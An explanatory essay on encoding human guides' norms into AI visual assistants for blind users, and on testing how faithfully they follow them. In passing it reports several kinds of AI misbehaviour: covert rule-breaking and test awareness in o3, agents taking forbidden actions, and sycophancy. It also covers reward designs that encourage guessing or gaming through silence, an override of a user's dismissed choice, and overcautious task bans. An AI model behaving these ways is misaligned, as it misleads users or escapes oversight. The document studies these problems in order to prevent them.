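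Most of this is ordinary initiative, and only the override goes further.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the override mathematically. The handler proposes an action, and the dog obeys or refuses. If it refuses, nothing changes. The handler knows which actions lead to the goal but can't tell which of the others are harmful, but the dog can. The dog gains a point for refusing a harmful action, and loses one for refusing a harmless action or obeying a harmful one. Its best policy is to refuse every harmful action and obey otherwise, and the pair then reach the goal whenever a safe route exists.

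Hornig and Mirsky also identify "safety traps", in which no harmless action leads to the goal. A user would be in one if stranded on a traffic island with a dog that rightly refuses every attempt to leave. The dog keeps collecting points while the user remains stranded. A human guide would suggest calling for help, an option the basic game doesn't include.

The result depends on the dog always knowing which commands are harmful. If an AI instead puts the chance of harm at *q*, refusing earns it *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, points on average, and obeying earns it −*q*. It should therefore refuse only if *q* is more than one third, which means it would obey a command with a 30% chance of getting the user run over. If obeying a harmful command lost the AI 100 points instead of one, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and the AI would refuse many harmless commands. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge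 that real AI systems make mistakes and that real streets change, while the game's environment is fixed.

A speaking assistant can largely avoid this dilemma. A guide dog can only stop or pull, but an assistant can say, "There may be a car coming from the left," and the user can wait and listen. The assistant therefore has less reason to refuse than the dog does.

When a guide dog stops, the handler learns that something is wrong, but when an AI refuses to describe a road or read a letter, the user learns nothing about either. An agent should therefore decline to say "go" when it can't see enough, but still describe what it can see.

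A robot that physically leads the user is closer to a guide dog, and it may be right to stop at a kerb even when it is unsure. Pulling the user somewhere else requires more confidence, because the new path might be worse. Mirsky would give the robot's human designers ultimate control over it. Deference also requires that the person being led be able to let go of the robot, as a handler can let go of a dog's harness.

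### Agents that operate a screen

One of Mirsky's examples of disobedience is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This would be alarming for a user who can't see the screen, because they might sign a document without knowing that it differed from the one they had approved. A human guide who did this would be taking over, even if the correction was good.

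Guides' norms extend beyond what a camera shows. Aira's interpreters were helping users make slides, banners and résumés in 2018, and Xie and colleagues list screen sharing among the forms of remote help. AI agents can go further and operate the computer themselves. Suppose a blind user asks one to book the cheapest morning train. It finds a £40 ticket for the 9.10, but the ticket is non-refundable and the box for £6 of insurance is already ticked.

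The norms apply with few changes. The agent should untick the insurance or ask about it, since the user never chose it. Before paying, it should tell the user that the ticket is non-refundable, because that could change the user's mind. It should not mention the banner advertising hotels. If it can't tell whether the payment went through, it should say so rather than try again and risk buying a second ticket.

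The silence rule has no direct equivalent, but one of the reasons for it still applies. Many blind people use a screen reader, which speaks the text on the screen. An agent that talks over the screen reader makes it hard to hear, just as a guide who talks at a kerb makes it hard to hear traffic.

The norm about responsibility changes the most. Remote guides leave safety to the user partly because they can't catch someone who falls. An agent with its cursor on the "Pay" button can prevent a mistaken payment by not clicking. This puts it in the position of an in-person guide, so it should take similar care before any step it can't undo. The user also needs a way to stop the agent at any moment and find out exactly how far it has got, as they could by holding a guide's arm.

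These norms would also suit sighted people who leave an agent to work in the background, since they too act on reports of things they haven't seen. But sighted people can usually open the page and look. A blind user can check much of the page with a screen reader if the website is well made, and depends most on the agent when it isn't.

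## How norms are built into an agent's behaviour

Guides go quiet at street crossings, but an AI agent normally answers whenever it can. To make an agent follow this norm, a developer has to write it precisely enough to test and then encode it, usually by several methods at once because no single method is reliable enough.

### Writing a norm in six parts

A norm for an agent should state its trigger, the default action, the exceptions, its priority over other norms, who may change it, and the reason for it. In this form, the silence rule might read:

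| Part | The silence rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user is at a kerb listening for traffic, or is in the road |
| Default action | Describe the crossing beforehand, say "I'll be quiet now", then say nothing until the user reaches the far pavement |
| Exceptions | Answer questions about veering, obstacles and the distance to the far kerb in a few words. Correct veering unasked if the user requested this in advance. If the user has stopped in the road or left the crossing, name the nearest kerb or traffic island |
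| Priority | Comes before every other norm about speaking unasked, including warnings of obstacles |
| Who may change it | The user, for one crossing or for all of them, but no setting lets the agent say that it is safe to cross |
| Reason | The user judges traffic by ear, speech interferes with that, and the camera shows little of the traffic and shows it late |

Unlike Aira's rule, this version starts at the kerb and has an exception for emergencies. Aira's two-sentence explanation to users covers the trigger, the default and what the user may ask for, but not the rule's priority or the reason for it. An experienced interpreter can supply these, but an agent might not. If the developer has also written "always warn about obstacles", the agent has conflicting instructions while the user is crossing the road.

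The agent has to detect the trigger. A phone camera can't show that someone is listening, so the developer might use a substitute, such as the user having stopped within two metres of a kerb. The substitute will sometimes be wrong, for instance when the user is waiting for a taxi.

Including the reason helps with cases that the trigger doesn't fit. Tram tracks across a square aren't a road, but blind people cross them by ear too, so the agent should go quiet. A street closed for a market is a road, but silence there would only deprive the user of descriptions.

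### When a warning is worth the interruption

The developer also needs a way to decide which exceptions to allow. One simple rule is that the agent should speak if

*p* × *q* × *b* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a hazard that the user hasn't noticed, *q* is the chance that the warning arrives in time, *b* is the harm that a timely warning avoids, and *c* is the harm of the distraction.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a car is turning into the user's path, and users fail to notice one such car in five. Then *p* is 0.02. Let *c* be 1 for a single word such as "stop", and *b* be 200. These numbers are invented, and only the ratio of *b* to *c* matters.

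The value of *q* depends on the delay. Suppose the car is equally likely to come into view at any moment in the last four seconds before it would hit the user. If the user reacts *d* seconds after the camera records the car, the warning is in time with probability 1 − *d*/4. A remote guide's warning takes about 3.5 seconds in all, so *q* is 0.125, the product is 0.5, and the guide should stay quiet. An agent using glasses with side-facing cameras might need only 1.5 seconds, which raises *q* to 0.625 and the product to 2.5, so the agent should speak. With these numbers, a warning is worth giving only if the delay is under three seconds.

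| Remark and total delay | *p* | *q* | *b* | *c* | *p* × *q* × *b* | Speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop", 3.5 seconds | 0.02 | 0.125 | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| "Stop", 1.5 seconds | 0.02 | 0.625 | 200 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| A two-second sentence about the car, 3 seconds | 0.02 | 0.25 | 200 | 4 | 1 | No |
| "Left a bit" to a user who is veering, 3.5 seconds | 0.1 | 0.95 | 20 | 1 | 1.9 | Yes |

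The two-second sentence comes from the same fast agent that should say "stop". Because the sentence takes longer to say than "stop", it is more likely to come too late, and it masks four times as much sound.

Current assistants are too slow for any of this. VIA-Agent, Zhao and colleagues' research assistant, took a median of 2.8 seconds to reply. If an unasked warning took as long, the user would react after about 4.3 seconds, and *q* would be zero. The connection accounted for only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds of the delay. Zhao and colleagues attribute the longest delays to the model's reasoning time, so a faster network would hardly help, but a small, separate car detector might.

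The formula leaves out the harm a late warning can do. A late "stop" can leave the user standing in front of the car. If that does 100 units of harm, the agent should speak only if *p* × (*q* × 200 − (1 − *q*) × 100) exceeds *c*. In the example, *q* then has to be above 0.5, so the delay has to be less than two seconds instead of three.

The agent can't observe *c*, which differs between people. This explains the apparent conflict between the silence rule and the last row of the table, where the agent would correct veering without being asked. For someone listening for a faint engine, *c* might be 3 instead of 1 even for a three-word message, and the agent should then stay quiet. A user who asks to hear about veering has told the agent that the distraction is worth it to them.

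An agent could recalculate this every second, but its estimates of *p* would be poor, and the user wouldn't know what to expect. For crossings, the developer would do better to use the formula in advance to choose the default and the exceptions.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to encode a norm is to put it in the system prompt, the text that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. The developer can read it, change it in minutes and try again. VIA-Agent works mainly this way. Zhao and colleagues gave an existing model a role, a set of principles, worked examples and a series of steps to follow before each reply. They also showed the model only the two most recent exchanges, so that older ones wouldn't distract it from the goal.

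They then removed parts of the design and tested what was left on a cluttered indoor route:

| Version | Mean time | Mean length of output | Trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VIA-Agent | 96 s | 28.5 words | 6.2 |
| Without the measures for brevity | 132 s | 47.3 words | 5.9 |
| Without the measures for honesty about uncertainty | 127 s | 34.6 words | 4.7 |

The norm about uncertainty also made the agent's wording more informative. When identifying objects, the agent was right in 96% of its confident claims and 81% of its hedged ones, so users had a reason to check when it said "I think".

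But a model follows its prompt only most of the time. Nearly a third of VIA-Agent's replies still contained visual wording that the user couldn't act on. Such a lapse is a nuisance in a shop but could be dangerous while crossing a road. Suppose an agent decides every second whether to speak and obeys the silence rule 98% of the time. If its lapses are independent, it will speak during about 18% of ten-second crossings.

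A model produces text every time the software calls it, so to let it stay silent, the developer has to provide an output that means "say nothing" and have the software discard it. For the model to give warnings the user hasn't asked for, the software must also call it when the user hasn't spoken. A prompt can't make up for software that doesn't do this or is too slow. Zhao and colleagues first ran the same instructions on a system that handled one request at a time, and each turn took more than 15 seconds.

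### Training on good calls

In supervised training, the developer collects examples of situations with good responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more likely. The model then needs fewer instructions, and it can pick up habits that nobody has put into words. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, the Cornell diary study, recommends using examples written to show its nine behaviours and successful calls between blind people and human assistants.

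*GuideDog*, a dataset of street scenes, is the most direct attempt to train a model on guides' written norms. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) condensed guiding manuals, advice from Be My Eyes and earlier research into three standards: describe the surroundings, give information about obstacles, and finish with a summary and a direction. They extracted 22,084 images from walking videos filmed in 46 countries. AI models described each image according to these standards, giving distances in steps and directions as clock positions, and three sighted people checked and corrected about 2,100 of the descriptions.

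Training on the unchecked descriptions considerably changed the style of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from early 2025. Fourteen people rated how well several models followed the standards, and Qwen2.5-VL's average rose from 2.48 to 3.59 out of 5. GPT-4o scored 3.90 without the training. Qwen2.5-VL improved less at judging distances than at stating them in phrases such as "four steps away". In a test of which of two objects was closer and which was farther, it got both right in 41.5% of cases after training, up from 22.2%, while GPT-4o did so in 67.1%.

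The standards also nearly reverse the order interpreters use, which is safety first and surroundings last. Kim and colleagues' example description of the surroundings is 21 words long and takes about eight seconds to say. Their example of a hazard is a signpost four steps ahead, which a walking user would reach in under three seconds. If an agent gave both in the prescribed order, the user would walk into the post while the agent was still describing the surroundings. Their example of a closing direction begins "To navigate safely, proceed straight ahead", which an Aira interpreter is not allowed to say.

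These faults come partly from using still pictures, with no one actually walking. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise against using models trained on the data as navigation aids without further safeguards and testing in real conditions.

Every picture in the dataset comes with a description, so a model trained on it gets no examples in which the right response is silence. Kim and colleagues also filtered out pictures in which the camera pointed at the sky or something blocked the view. That makes sense for a dataset of descriptions, but a model could learn from those pictures to say "I can't see the path, lift the phone a little."

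The developer has to turn the silences in recorded calls into training examples. One way is to divide each call into seconds and label each second with what the guide started to say, or with "nothing". If guides start a remark in one second out of ten, a model that never speaks will match them 90% of the time. The developer therefore has to give extra weight to the seconds in which a guide started a remark, and to those in which a guide could easily have spoken but didn't, such as at crossings.

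### Rewriting the answers in EgoBlind

EgoBlind, which is closer to real use, has 5,311 questions about 1,329 videos that blind and low-vision people filmed in their daily lives. The original answers are mostly factual and often leave out the direction or detail a user would need. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) revised them in *PAVE* to meet six criteria drawn from research on blind people's preferences: correct directions, correct distances, safe and usable advice, no invented details, enough information, and brevity.

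AI models did most of the revision. GPT-4o mini scored each answer out of 100, and Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote those that scored below 85. Four people then checked every question and answer against the video. Li and colleagues trained three small open models, all first released between August 2024 and early 2025, on the resulting data. The table gives the share of test questions each model answered correctly.

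| Stage | InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Trained on the original answers | 55.6% | 53.1% | 52.2% |
| Trained on the revised answers | 62.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| With new instructions, varied by type of question | 66.1% | 63.1% | 55.3% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 67.0% | 63.8% | 55.6% |

Every model improved most when the researchers revised the answers it was trained on. Some of this improvement may be an artefact, because they marked every model against answers revised in the same way, which gave models trained on that style an advantage over those trained on the originals. Still, better examples seem to have mattered more than the elaborate methods that followed.

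Li and colleagues varied the model's instructions by the first word of the question. "How" and "where" led to instructions about directions and steps, "what" to instructions about facts, and everything else to instructions about making a decision. This adds no delay, and it works for "Where's the lift?" But "Can you tell me where the lift is?" begins with "can", so the model would get the decision instructions, as if it were a yes-or-no question. The method also doesn't cover remarks that nobody asked for, because there is no question to base the instructions on.

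The best model answered 75.1% of safety questions correctly, up from 46.5% before training. All the models failed when movement blurred a hazard and when they had to update the direction of an exit after the user turned, and better wording doesn't help with either problem.

### Rewarding answers that follow the norm

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be another AI model with a written list of criteria, called a rubric. The developer needs a way to tell better answers from worse ones, but doesn't need a perfect example for every situation.

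Li and colleagues' grader marked each answer as correct or incorrect and rated its quality from 0 to 5. The reward was 2 points for a correct answer, plus a fifth of the quality rating. A correct answer therefore earned 2 to 3 points and an incorrect one at most 1, so a high quality rating could never make up for an incorrect answer. On a question about opening a door, "Pull the door handle" was correct but got only 3 for quality. An answer that also told the user the handle was on their right and to pull it towards them got 5.

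The model gave eight answers to each question. The researchers discarded questions where all eight were wrong, or where all eight were right and similar in quality, because comparing those answers would teach the model little. This is efficient, but the model learns nothing from the hazards it always misses. That may partly explain why reinforcement learning raised every model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

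The reward also encourages guessing. Suppose the grader marks "I can't tell" as incorrect because the video is clear enough for the answer key. The model then gets at most 1 point for admitting doubt, while a correct guess of good quality gets 2.8 and a wrong one might get 0. With those scores, guessing is better on average whenever the model's chance of being right is above 36%, which is far too low a threshold for reading a medicine label. If a confident wrong answer lost 3 points, the threshold would rise to 69%.

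A rubric for the silence rule could deduct 5 points for an unprompted remark during a crossing and 10 for saying it is safe to cross, and add 2 for a short, correct answer to a question about veering. An agent could avoid nearly all the penalties by treating every pavement as a crossing and hardly ever speaking, so the training also has to include ordinary walks where the agent loses points for not mentioning a hazard such as an open cellar door.

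### Reasoning from the written norm

A developer can also train a model to reason about a specification before it answers, as in deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in December 2024. The developer gives a model the specification, has it write out its reasoning about which rules apply, and keeps the good examples. The developer then trains the model on those examples without the specification in the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules. After that, the developer applies reinforcement learning with a grader that is given the specification.

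This method makes the most use of the "reason" part of a norm. An agent that knows why guides stop talking could work out that it should also stay silent at tram tracks, without an example or rule that mentions trams. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research used the method to train the o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The model had also become more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may account for part of the fall.

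The main drawback of reasoning for a guide is the time it takes, as VIA-Agent's delays showed. It also doesn't always improve the answer. When Li and colleagues prompted models to work through every question step by step, InternVL2.5's accuracy rose from 62.5% with a plain prompt to 65.0%, but Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 55.6% to 53.1%. Reading a sign mostly requires seeing it clearly, and further reasoning can change a right answer to a wrong one.

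An agent can avoid the delay by reasoning before it needs to act. While the user is still walking towards a junction, the agent has time to work out that this is a crossing, that the user has asked to hear about veering, and that there is a traffic island halfway, and to plan its guidance accordingly. Once the user is in the road, the agent only has to follow that plan.

### Limits outside the model

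A developer can enforce some norms in ordinary software, which blocks the agent's speech whatever the model produces. For the silence rule, it might work as follows:

1. A detector estimates from the video, the phone's position and the user's pace whether the user is at a kerb or in the road.
2. If so, the software plays a short tone and blocks all unasked speech.
3. If the user asks a question, the software lets through one answer of up to six words.
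4. When the user is back on the pavement, the software plays another tone and lifts the block.

Without the tones, a user can't tell whether the agent is silent because it is following the rule or because the app has crashed. The software also has to allow corrections for veering, if the user asked for them, and remarks that fall under the emergency exception, but each exception gives the model another opportunity to speak at the wrong time.

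The block works only when the detector recognises a crossing. If it recognises 95% of them, a user who crosses ten roads a day may have the agent talk during one crossing every two days. A more sensitive detector would cause more false alarms, in which the agent goes quiet beside a driveway and can't mention the bollard ahead. False alarms are probably less serious than missed crossings, as long as the user hears the tone and knows to rely on the cane.

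Simpler limits need no detector. VIA-Agent limits each reply to 128 tokens (word fragments), which prevents a long description even if the model ignores its instructions to be brief. But the limit cuts off the end of a reply regardless of its importance, so if the model describes the scenery before a hazard, the warning may be lost.

Restrictions on whole tasks, such as the exclusion of outdoor navigation from the trial of Aira AI, are cruder still. Troy Otillio, Aira's chief executive, said that the model could navigate outdoors but that Aira and Google wanted to start with lower risks. Jonathan Mosen, who interviewed him for the National Federation of the Blind's podcast, said this could seem patronising, because blind people are responsible for their own safety and have a cane and their hearing. He gave the example of a shopper at a farmers' market, who could use the AI to hear what was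 on each table only if rain forced the market inside.

Otillio largely agreed. He said that the caution was about crossing streets, that Google was applying a general policy, and that the trial could probably accommodate the market. The trigger ("outdoors") is much broader than the reason (traffic). A trigger based on roads with moving vehicles would let the shopper use the AI in the market and still keep it quiet on the way home.

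### Settings that the user controls

Settings implement the "who may change it" part of a norm. The Cornell diary study recommends letting users adjust an assistant's behaviour to their needs, including by type of task. A user could then have labels read word for word but rooms described in a sentence. Settings suit norms on which reasonable users differ, and the developer doesn't have to guess what everyone wants.

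One way to apply a setting is to add it to the prompt. *Towards Making Street View Accessible Using Context-Aware Multimodal AI* (Kane, Froehlich and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for exploring Google's street-level pictures through AI descriptions. The model receives fixed instructions, the current view, information about the location and, if the user has provided one, a personal profile. The profile is flexible because users can include details the developer didn't foresee, such as "I have some sight in my left eye". But the model may fail to follow the profile, like any other instruction, so a setting such as "never speak while I'm crossing" should be enforced by the software that blocks speech.

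Settings don't help people who never open them, and a long list of switches is tedious to go through with a screen reader. The agent could instead ask about veering at the first crossing, as an interpreter might, and offer to remember the answer. According to Aira's *Meet Project Astra*, the original version of Aira AI remembered things only within a session, so users would have to repeat their preferences every time.

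### What Aira and Google DeepMind have built

Aira AI is the most ambitious attempt to build interpreters' habits into an agent, and it combines several of these methods. Otillio said that DeepMind had trained the model directly on calls that users contributed. By April 2025, Aira had completed the first phase of collecting these calls, in which thousands of users took part. Aira AI was meant to perform as well as a professional interpreter on the tasks it was trained for.

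The interpreters who silently monitored the trial could take over if the AI invented something or the user became frustrated. They also gave feedback that the developers used to improve the AI. This feedback adds professional judgement that recordings alone lack, since an interpreter can object to a remark that the user was happy with.

The developers were still working on basic habits of conversation in 2025. Otillio mentioned judging from a pause when the AI should interrupt, and deciding how much it should do without being asked. He wanted to get these right before attempting anything as complex as outdoor navigation.

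The developers were tuning several tasks, including search. A user walking around a market can ask the AI to look for bananas, and it keeps watching and speaks when it sees them. ChatGPT couldn't do this in Chang and colleagues' study. But even if Aira AI keeps watching, a user who hears nothing can't tell whether it has seen no bananas or has stopped looking. Otillio wondered how often a human interpreter would say "I'm still looking". The developers could try to learn the interval from recordings, but an AI may need to reassure users more often than a person does, because users have had assistants go silent on them before. A faint tick every ten seconds might reassure them without words.

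Outsiders can't easily tell how well the resulting AI follows interpreters' norms. *Google and Aira Launch AI Visual Interpreter Pilot Project* (Danielsen, 2025) reports that testers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The trial also excluded street crossings, so it offered little evidence of whether the AI had learned the silence rule. The recordings may well include interpreters going quiet at crossings, but the model would learn from this only if the developers treated silence as behaviour to imitate.

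By May 2026, Aira was offering its AI hands-free through Meta's smart glasses. Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to replace any of its few hundred interpreters, because some tasks were still too difficult for AI. Otillio gave the example of telling a user how many stairs are left. An agent that miscounts could cause a fall, which is another reason for it to stay quiet while a user is on stairs.

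## How to check that the agent follows the norms faithfully

An agent follows a norm faithfully to the extent that its behaviour matches how skilled guides and users understand the norm, including its exceptions. Suppose an agent starts describing a bakery while its user stands at a kerb listening for cars. The developer may have told the agent to go quiet only once the user is in the road, whereas a skilled guide would go quiet at the kerb. Or the developer may have written the rule correctly and the model did not follow it. Even if the agent had kept quiet, the silence would have been pointless if it did not help users cross more safely.

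Faithfulness therefore depends on three links, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Link | Example of a failure | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| From practice to the written norm | The rule leaves out an exception that every good guide makes | Guides and users correct the rule and apply it to new cases |
| From the written norm to behaviour | The agent talks in the road despite the rule | Paired scenarios, replayed calls, ratings by people who don't know who spoke |
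| From behaviour to the user's good | The agent follows the rule, but users are no safer or better informed | Supervised trials on real routes |

Testing only whether a written rule matches good practice, or only whether the agent follows the rule, can overstate how well the agent behaves. Suppose the rule matches good practice in 90% of situations and the agent follows the rule in 90%. The agent will score 90% on a test of whether it follows the rule, but it will act as a good guide would in only 81% of situations if the two kinds of mistake are independent and never cancel out.

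### Correcting the written norm

A developer can check a written norm before building anything:

1. Guides and users who didn't help to draft the norm read it and name cases in which they would break it. The developer revises it.
2. A new group applies the revised norm to cases that nobody used in drafting, going only by the text.
3. Another group, which has never seen the norm, says what a good guide would do in the same cases.

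If the last two groups give different answers, the text leaves out part of the practice. Aira's navigation policy would fail this test on the open dishwasher, because people following the text would not mention it, while people imagining a good guide would.

The six-part silence rule might fail this test too. It requires the agent to say nothing until the user reaches the far pavement. If the user stops on a traffic island to wait for a gap in the second stream of traffic, a good guide might use the wait to describe the other half of the road, as they would at any kerb, but the rule's wording seems to forbid this.

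*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure how unclear such a rule is. Each rater says whether the rule permits an action and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The rater's score is 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited and 0.5 for neither. If the average score is *m*, the disagreement on that case is 4*m*(1 − *m*), which runs from 0 to 1.

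Suppose ten people judge whether the agent may describe the second half of the road. If eight say yes and two say no, *m* is 0.8 and the disagreement is 0.64. If they split five to five, *m* is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1. Both values are the same if all ten answer no to both questions. Dong and colleagues' method separates these two cases. The developer should rewrite the rule when nobody can tell what it means, but a user setting may be better when people are sure and disagree, because they may want different things.

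Dong and colleagues also tried replacing the people with AI models playing stakeholders. The simulated disagreement tracked real disagreement fairly well, but they compared the two in only one domain, university rules on speech. Asking cane users about a traffic island is much better than having a model guess what they would say.

Rules can also lose part of their meaning when a developer turns a long document into a list of testable statements. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 rules from eleven policy documents. An expert compared 56 of them with the original passages and judged 94.6% faithful, but the extraction tended to drop qualifiers. Without the qualifier "unless the user asks", Aira's current silence rule would again be the total ban of 2018.

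One remedy is to include the cases in the specification along with the rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing written principles with human decisions on a varied set of cases, much as courts' decisions fill out a statute. However, the developer should leave some of those cases out of the specification so that the agent can be tested on new ones.

### Paired scenarios

To test whether the agent follows the written norm, a developer can give it two scenarios that differ in only one detail. In some pairs, the detail should change what the agent does, and in others it shouldn't.

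| Scenario | Detail that differs | Should the action change? |
|---|---|---|
| User steps off a kerb | Traffic, or a street closed for a market | Yes: silence in traffic, description in the market |
| User is veering in the road | User asked beforehand to hear about veering, or asked for silence | Yes |
| User asks the dose on a box | Print is sharp, or blurred | Yes: read it, or say it isn't legible |
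| User asks about a shirt | User has been blind since birth, or for two years | No: mention the colour either way |
| User holds a 100 mg box | User asks "What's the dose?" or "This is the 200, isn't it?" | No: say 100 mg either way |

The last pair tests for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, which Chang and colleagues observed in ChatGPT's live video.

The agent should get credit for a pair of scenarios only if it handles both correctly. An agent that never speaks would pass every scenario in which silence is right, which could be half the test, but it would fail every pair in which the detail that differs between the scenarios should matter.

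Some test pairs should differ only in wording. Rhodes and Singer argue that a system "does not have the rule" if it follows it under one phrasing and breaks it under another. They designed a paraphrase test but haven't run it. They did measure the effect of pressure, by testing each rule with a direct request, a scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to push the model into breaking it. GPT-4o's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 lower under the push than under the direct request, while the scores of two Claude models hardly changed. A user in a hurry can apply this kind of pressure without meaning to, by saying "I'm late, just tell me if I can go."

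### Replaying recorded calls

Invented scenarios tend to be tidier than real calls. A developer with recordings of real calls can play one to the agent, pause it just before the guide speaks, and see what the agent would do next. The developer should also pause at some moments when the guide stayed silent, and at some points late in long calls, since an agent may follow the norms less closely over time.

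The guide's actual words are only one good answer. When Laura's hand came into view over the stained blanket, the volunteer told her to feel around. An agent that said "I can see your hand, move it towards the pillow" might have helped just as much, but software that compares wording would mark it wrong. People therefore have to rate the two turns, and they should do so without knowing whether a human or an AI spoke:

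1. The same synthetic voice reads both turns, in random order.
2. Sighted guides watch the video and rate whether each turn is accurate. Blind users rate whether they could act on it.
3. The raters first hear both turns after the same pause, and then again with the real delays, because a long delay would give the AI away but also makes an answer worse.
4. At the end, the raters guess which turns came from the AI. If they are right much more than half the time, their ratings may reflect what they think of AI.

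A replay can test only one turn at a time. The volunteer asked Laura to back up a little, so the recording shows her backing up even if the agent would have asked her to turn on a lamp. Replays would therefore have missed ChatGPT's main fault with the blanket, which was that it let Laura repeat the same loop four times. To test whole conversations, the developer needs people to act out calls with the agent.

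Close analysis of a few calls can also find faults that no rating form lists. Rudaz and colleagues reviewed their two recordings in three sessions, correcting the transcript and challenging one another's interpretations. All five researchers attended the last two sessions. This method is far too slow for thousands of calls but would suit those that raters disagree about.

### Agreement between raters

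Raters' verdicts are useful only if different raters give similar ones. Suppose two people rate 200 turns. They agree on 170 (85%), and each accepts 150 (75%).

| | Second rater accepts | Second rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater accepts | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| First rater rejects | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

Agreement of 85% sounds high, but some of it would happen by luck. If each rater accepted three quarters of the turns at random, they would both accept 0.75 × 0.75 of them and both reject 0.25 × 0.25, for a total of 62.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement the raters achieved:

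κ = (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.60

People often describe a kappa of 0.60 as moderate, but kappa falls sharply if bad turns are rare. If each rater accepted 180 of the 200 turns and they still agreed on 170, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only 0.17. Each would have rejected 20 turns, with only 5 in common. A test of an agent that is usually right therefore needs many bad turns, or the raters' agreement will be little evidence of whether they can recognise one.

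Guides disagree much more about some cases than others, so there isn't always a single norm for the agent to match. If ten guides would all warn about a cupboard door at head height, an agent that says nothing is wrong. But if five would warn about parked bicycles and five would let the user find them with the cane, either choice is defensible.

The developer can also compare the agent's agreement with guides to the guides' agreement with one another. If two guides reach a kappa of 0.60, it makes little sense to demand 0.80 from the agent. But a good average could still hide failures on cases where all the guides agree, so these cases need a separate score. The agent should also be consistent where guides disagree. If half the guides mention bicycles, an agent that mentions them on a random half of walks would match the guides' average, but users couldn't rely on it.

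### What tests of published specifications found

Nobody has published a test of this kind for guides' norms, but several teams have checked whether general-purpose models follow their developers' specifications. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers. An AI model wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in a specification, and other models graded the answers. The minimum standard was that a developer's models should satisfy its own specification when its own model is the grader. Anthropic's models did so 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

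OpenAI published its own test in March 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, though part of it comes from changes to the Model Spec after OpenAI trained the older models. GPT-5 Thinking, which did best, was also the grader, so it may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test weights trivial and vital clauses equally.

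Results also depend heavily on how researchers count violations. Rhodes and Singer found in November 2026 that GPT-4o's violation rate for the Model Spec's strictest rules was 36.2% when they counted individual answers, but 70.7% when they counted every rule it broke at least once. For the silence rule, a developer should report both the share of crossings in which the agent talked over traffic and the share of users who experienced this at least once.

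Agents that act may follow norms less faithfully than models that only answer. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a 2026 study of 16 models, found that every model took actions its own maker's usage policy forbids. The rate ranged from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. Assistants that operate a blind user's screen could have the same problem.

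These scores do not transfer directly to AI visual assistants. Guo and Wolfe's test uses only text, and a text model always gets a turn to answer, so none of the scores measures how well a model stays silent when it should.

### Ambiguous rules and AI graders

Some failures in these studies came from the rule. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as doing the task as asked and serving the business's interests. They then looked for requests that twelve models handled very differently. All five OpenAI models tested broke OpenAI's specification on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, and on 5.1% of requests where those five models disagreed strongly.

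Zhang and colleagues concluded that such cases often expose contradictions in the specification. One clause requires models to assume that users mean well, and others require them to avoid harm, so a model asked for risky research information may break one whichever way it answers. The inference isn't certain, since five models from one company could share a fault, but it gives developers an easy first check. They could test several models on a scenario where the user is in the road with a bollard ahead, under a specification that requires both silence and warnings about obstacles. If the models respond differently, the developer should reread the rules before retraining the models.

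Zhang and colleagues used three AI graders, which often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as problems, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Each pair of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. A version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.42, well below the 0.60 in the worked example. Most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights.

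Vague rules make compliance harder to check. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) used five open models as graders, with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. Among the most disputed was a rule against making assumptions about the user that the conversation doesn't support, which is close to a norm for human guides. Rewriting the rules helped, as did telling the graders how to read them, for example narrowly or according to their purpose.

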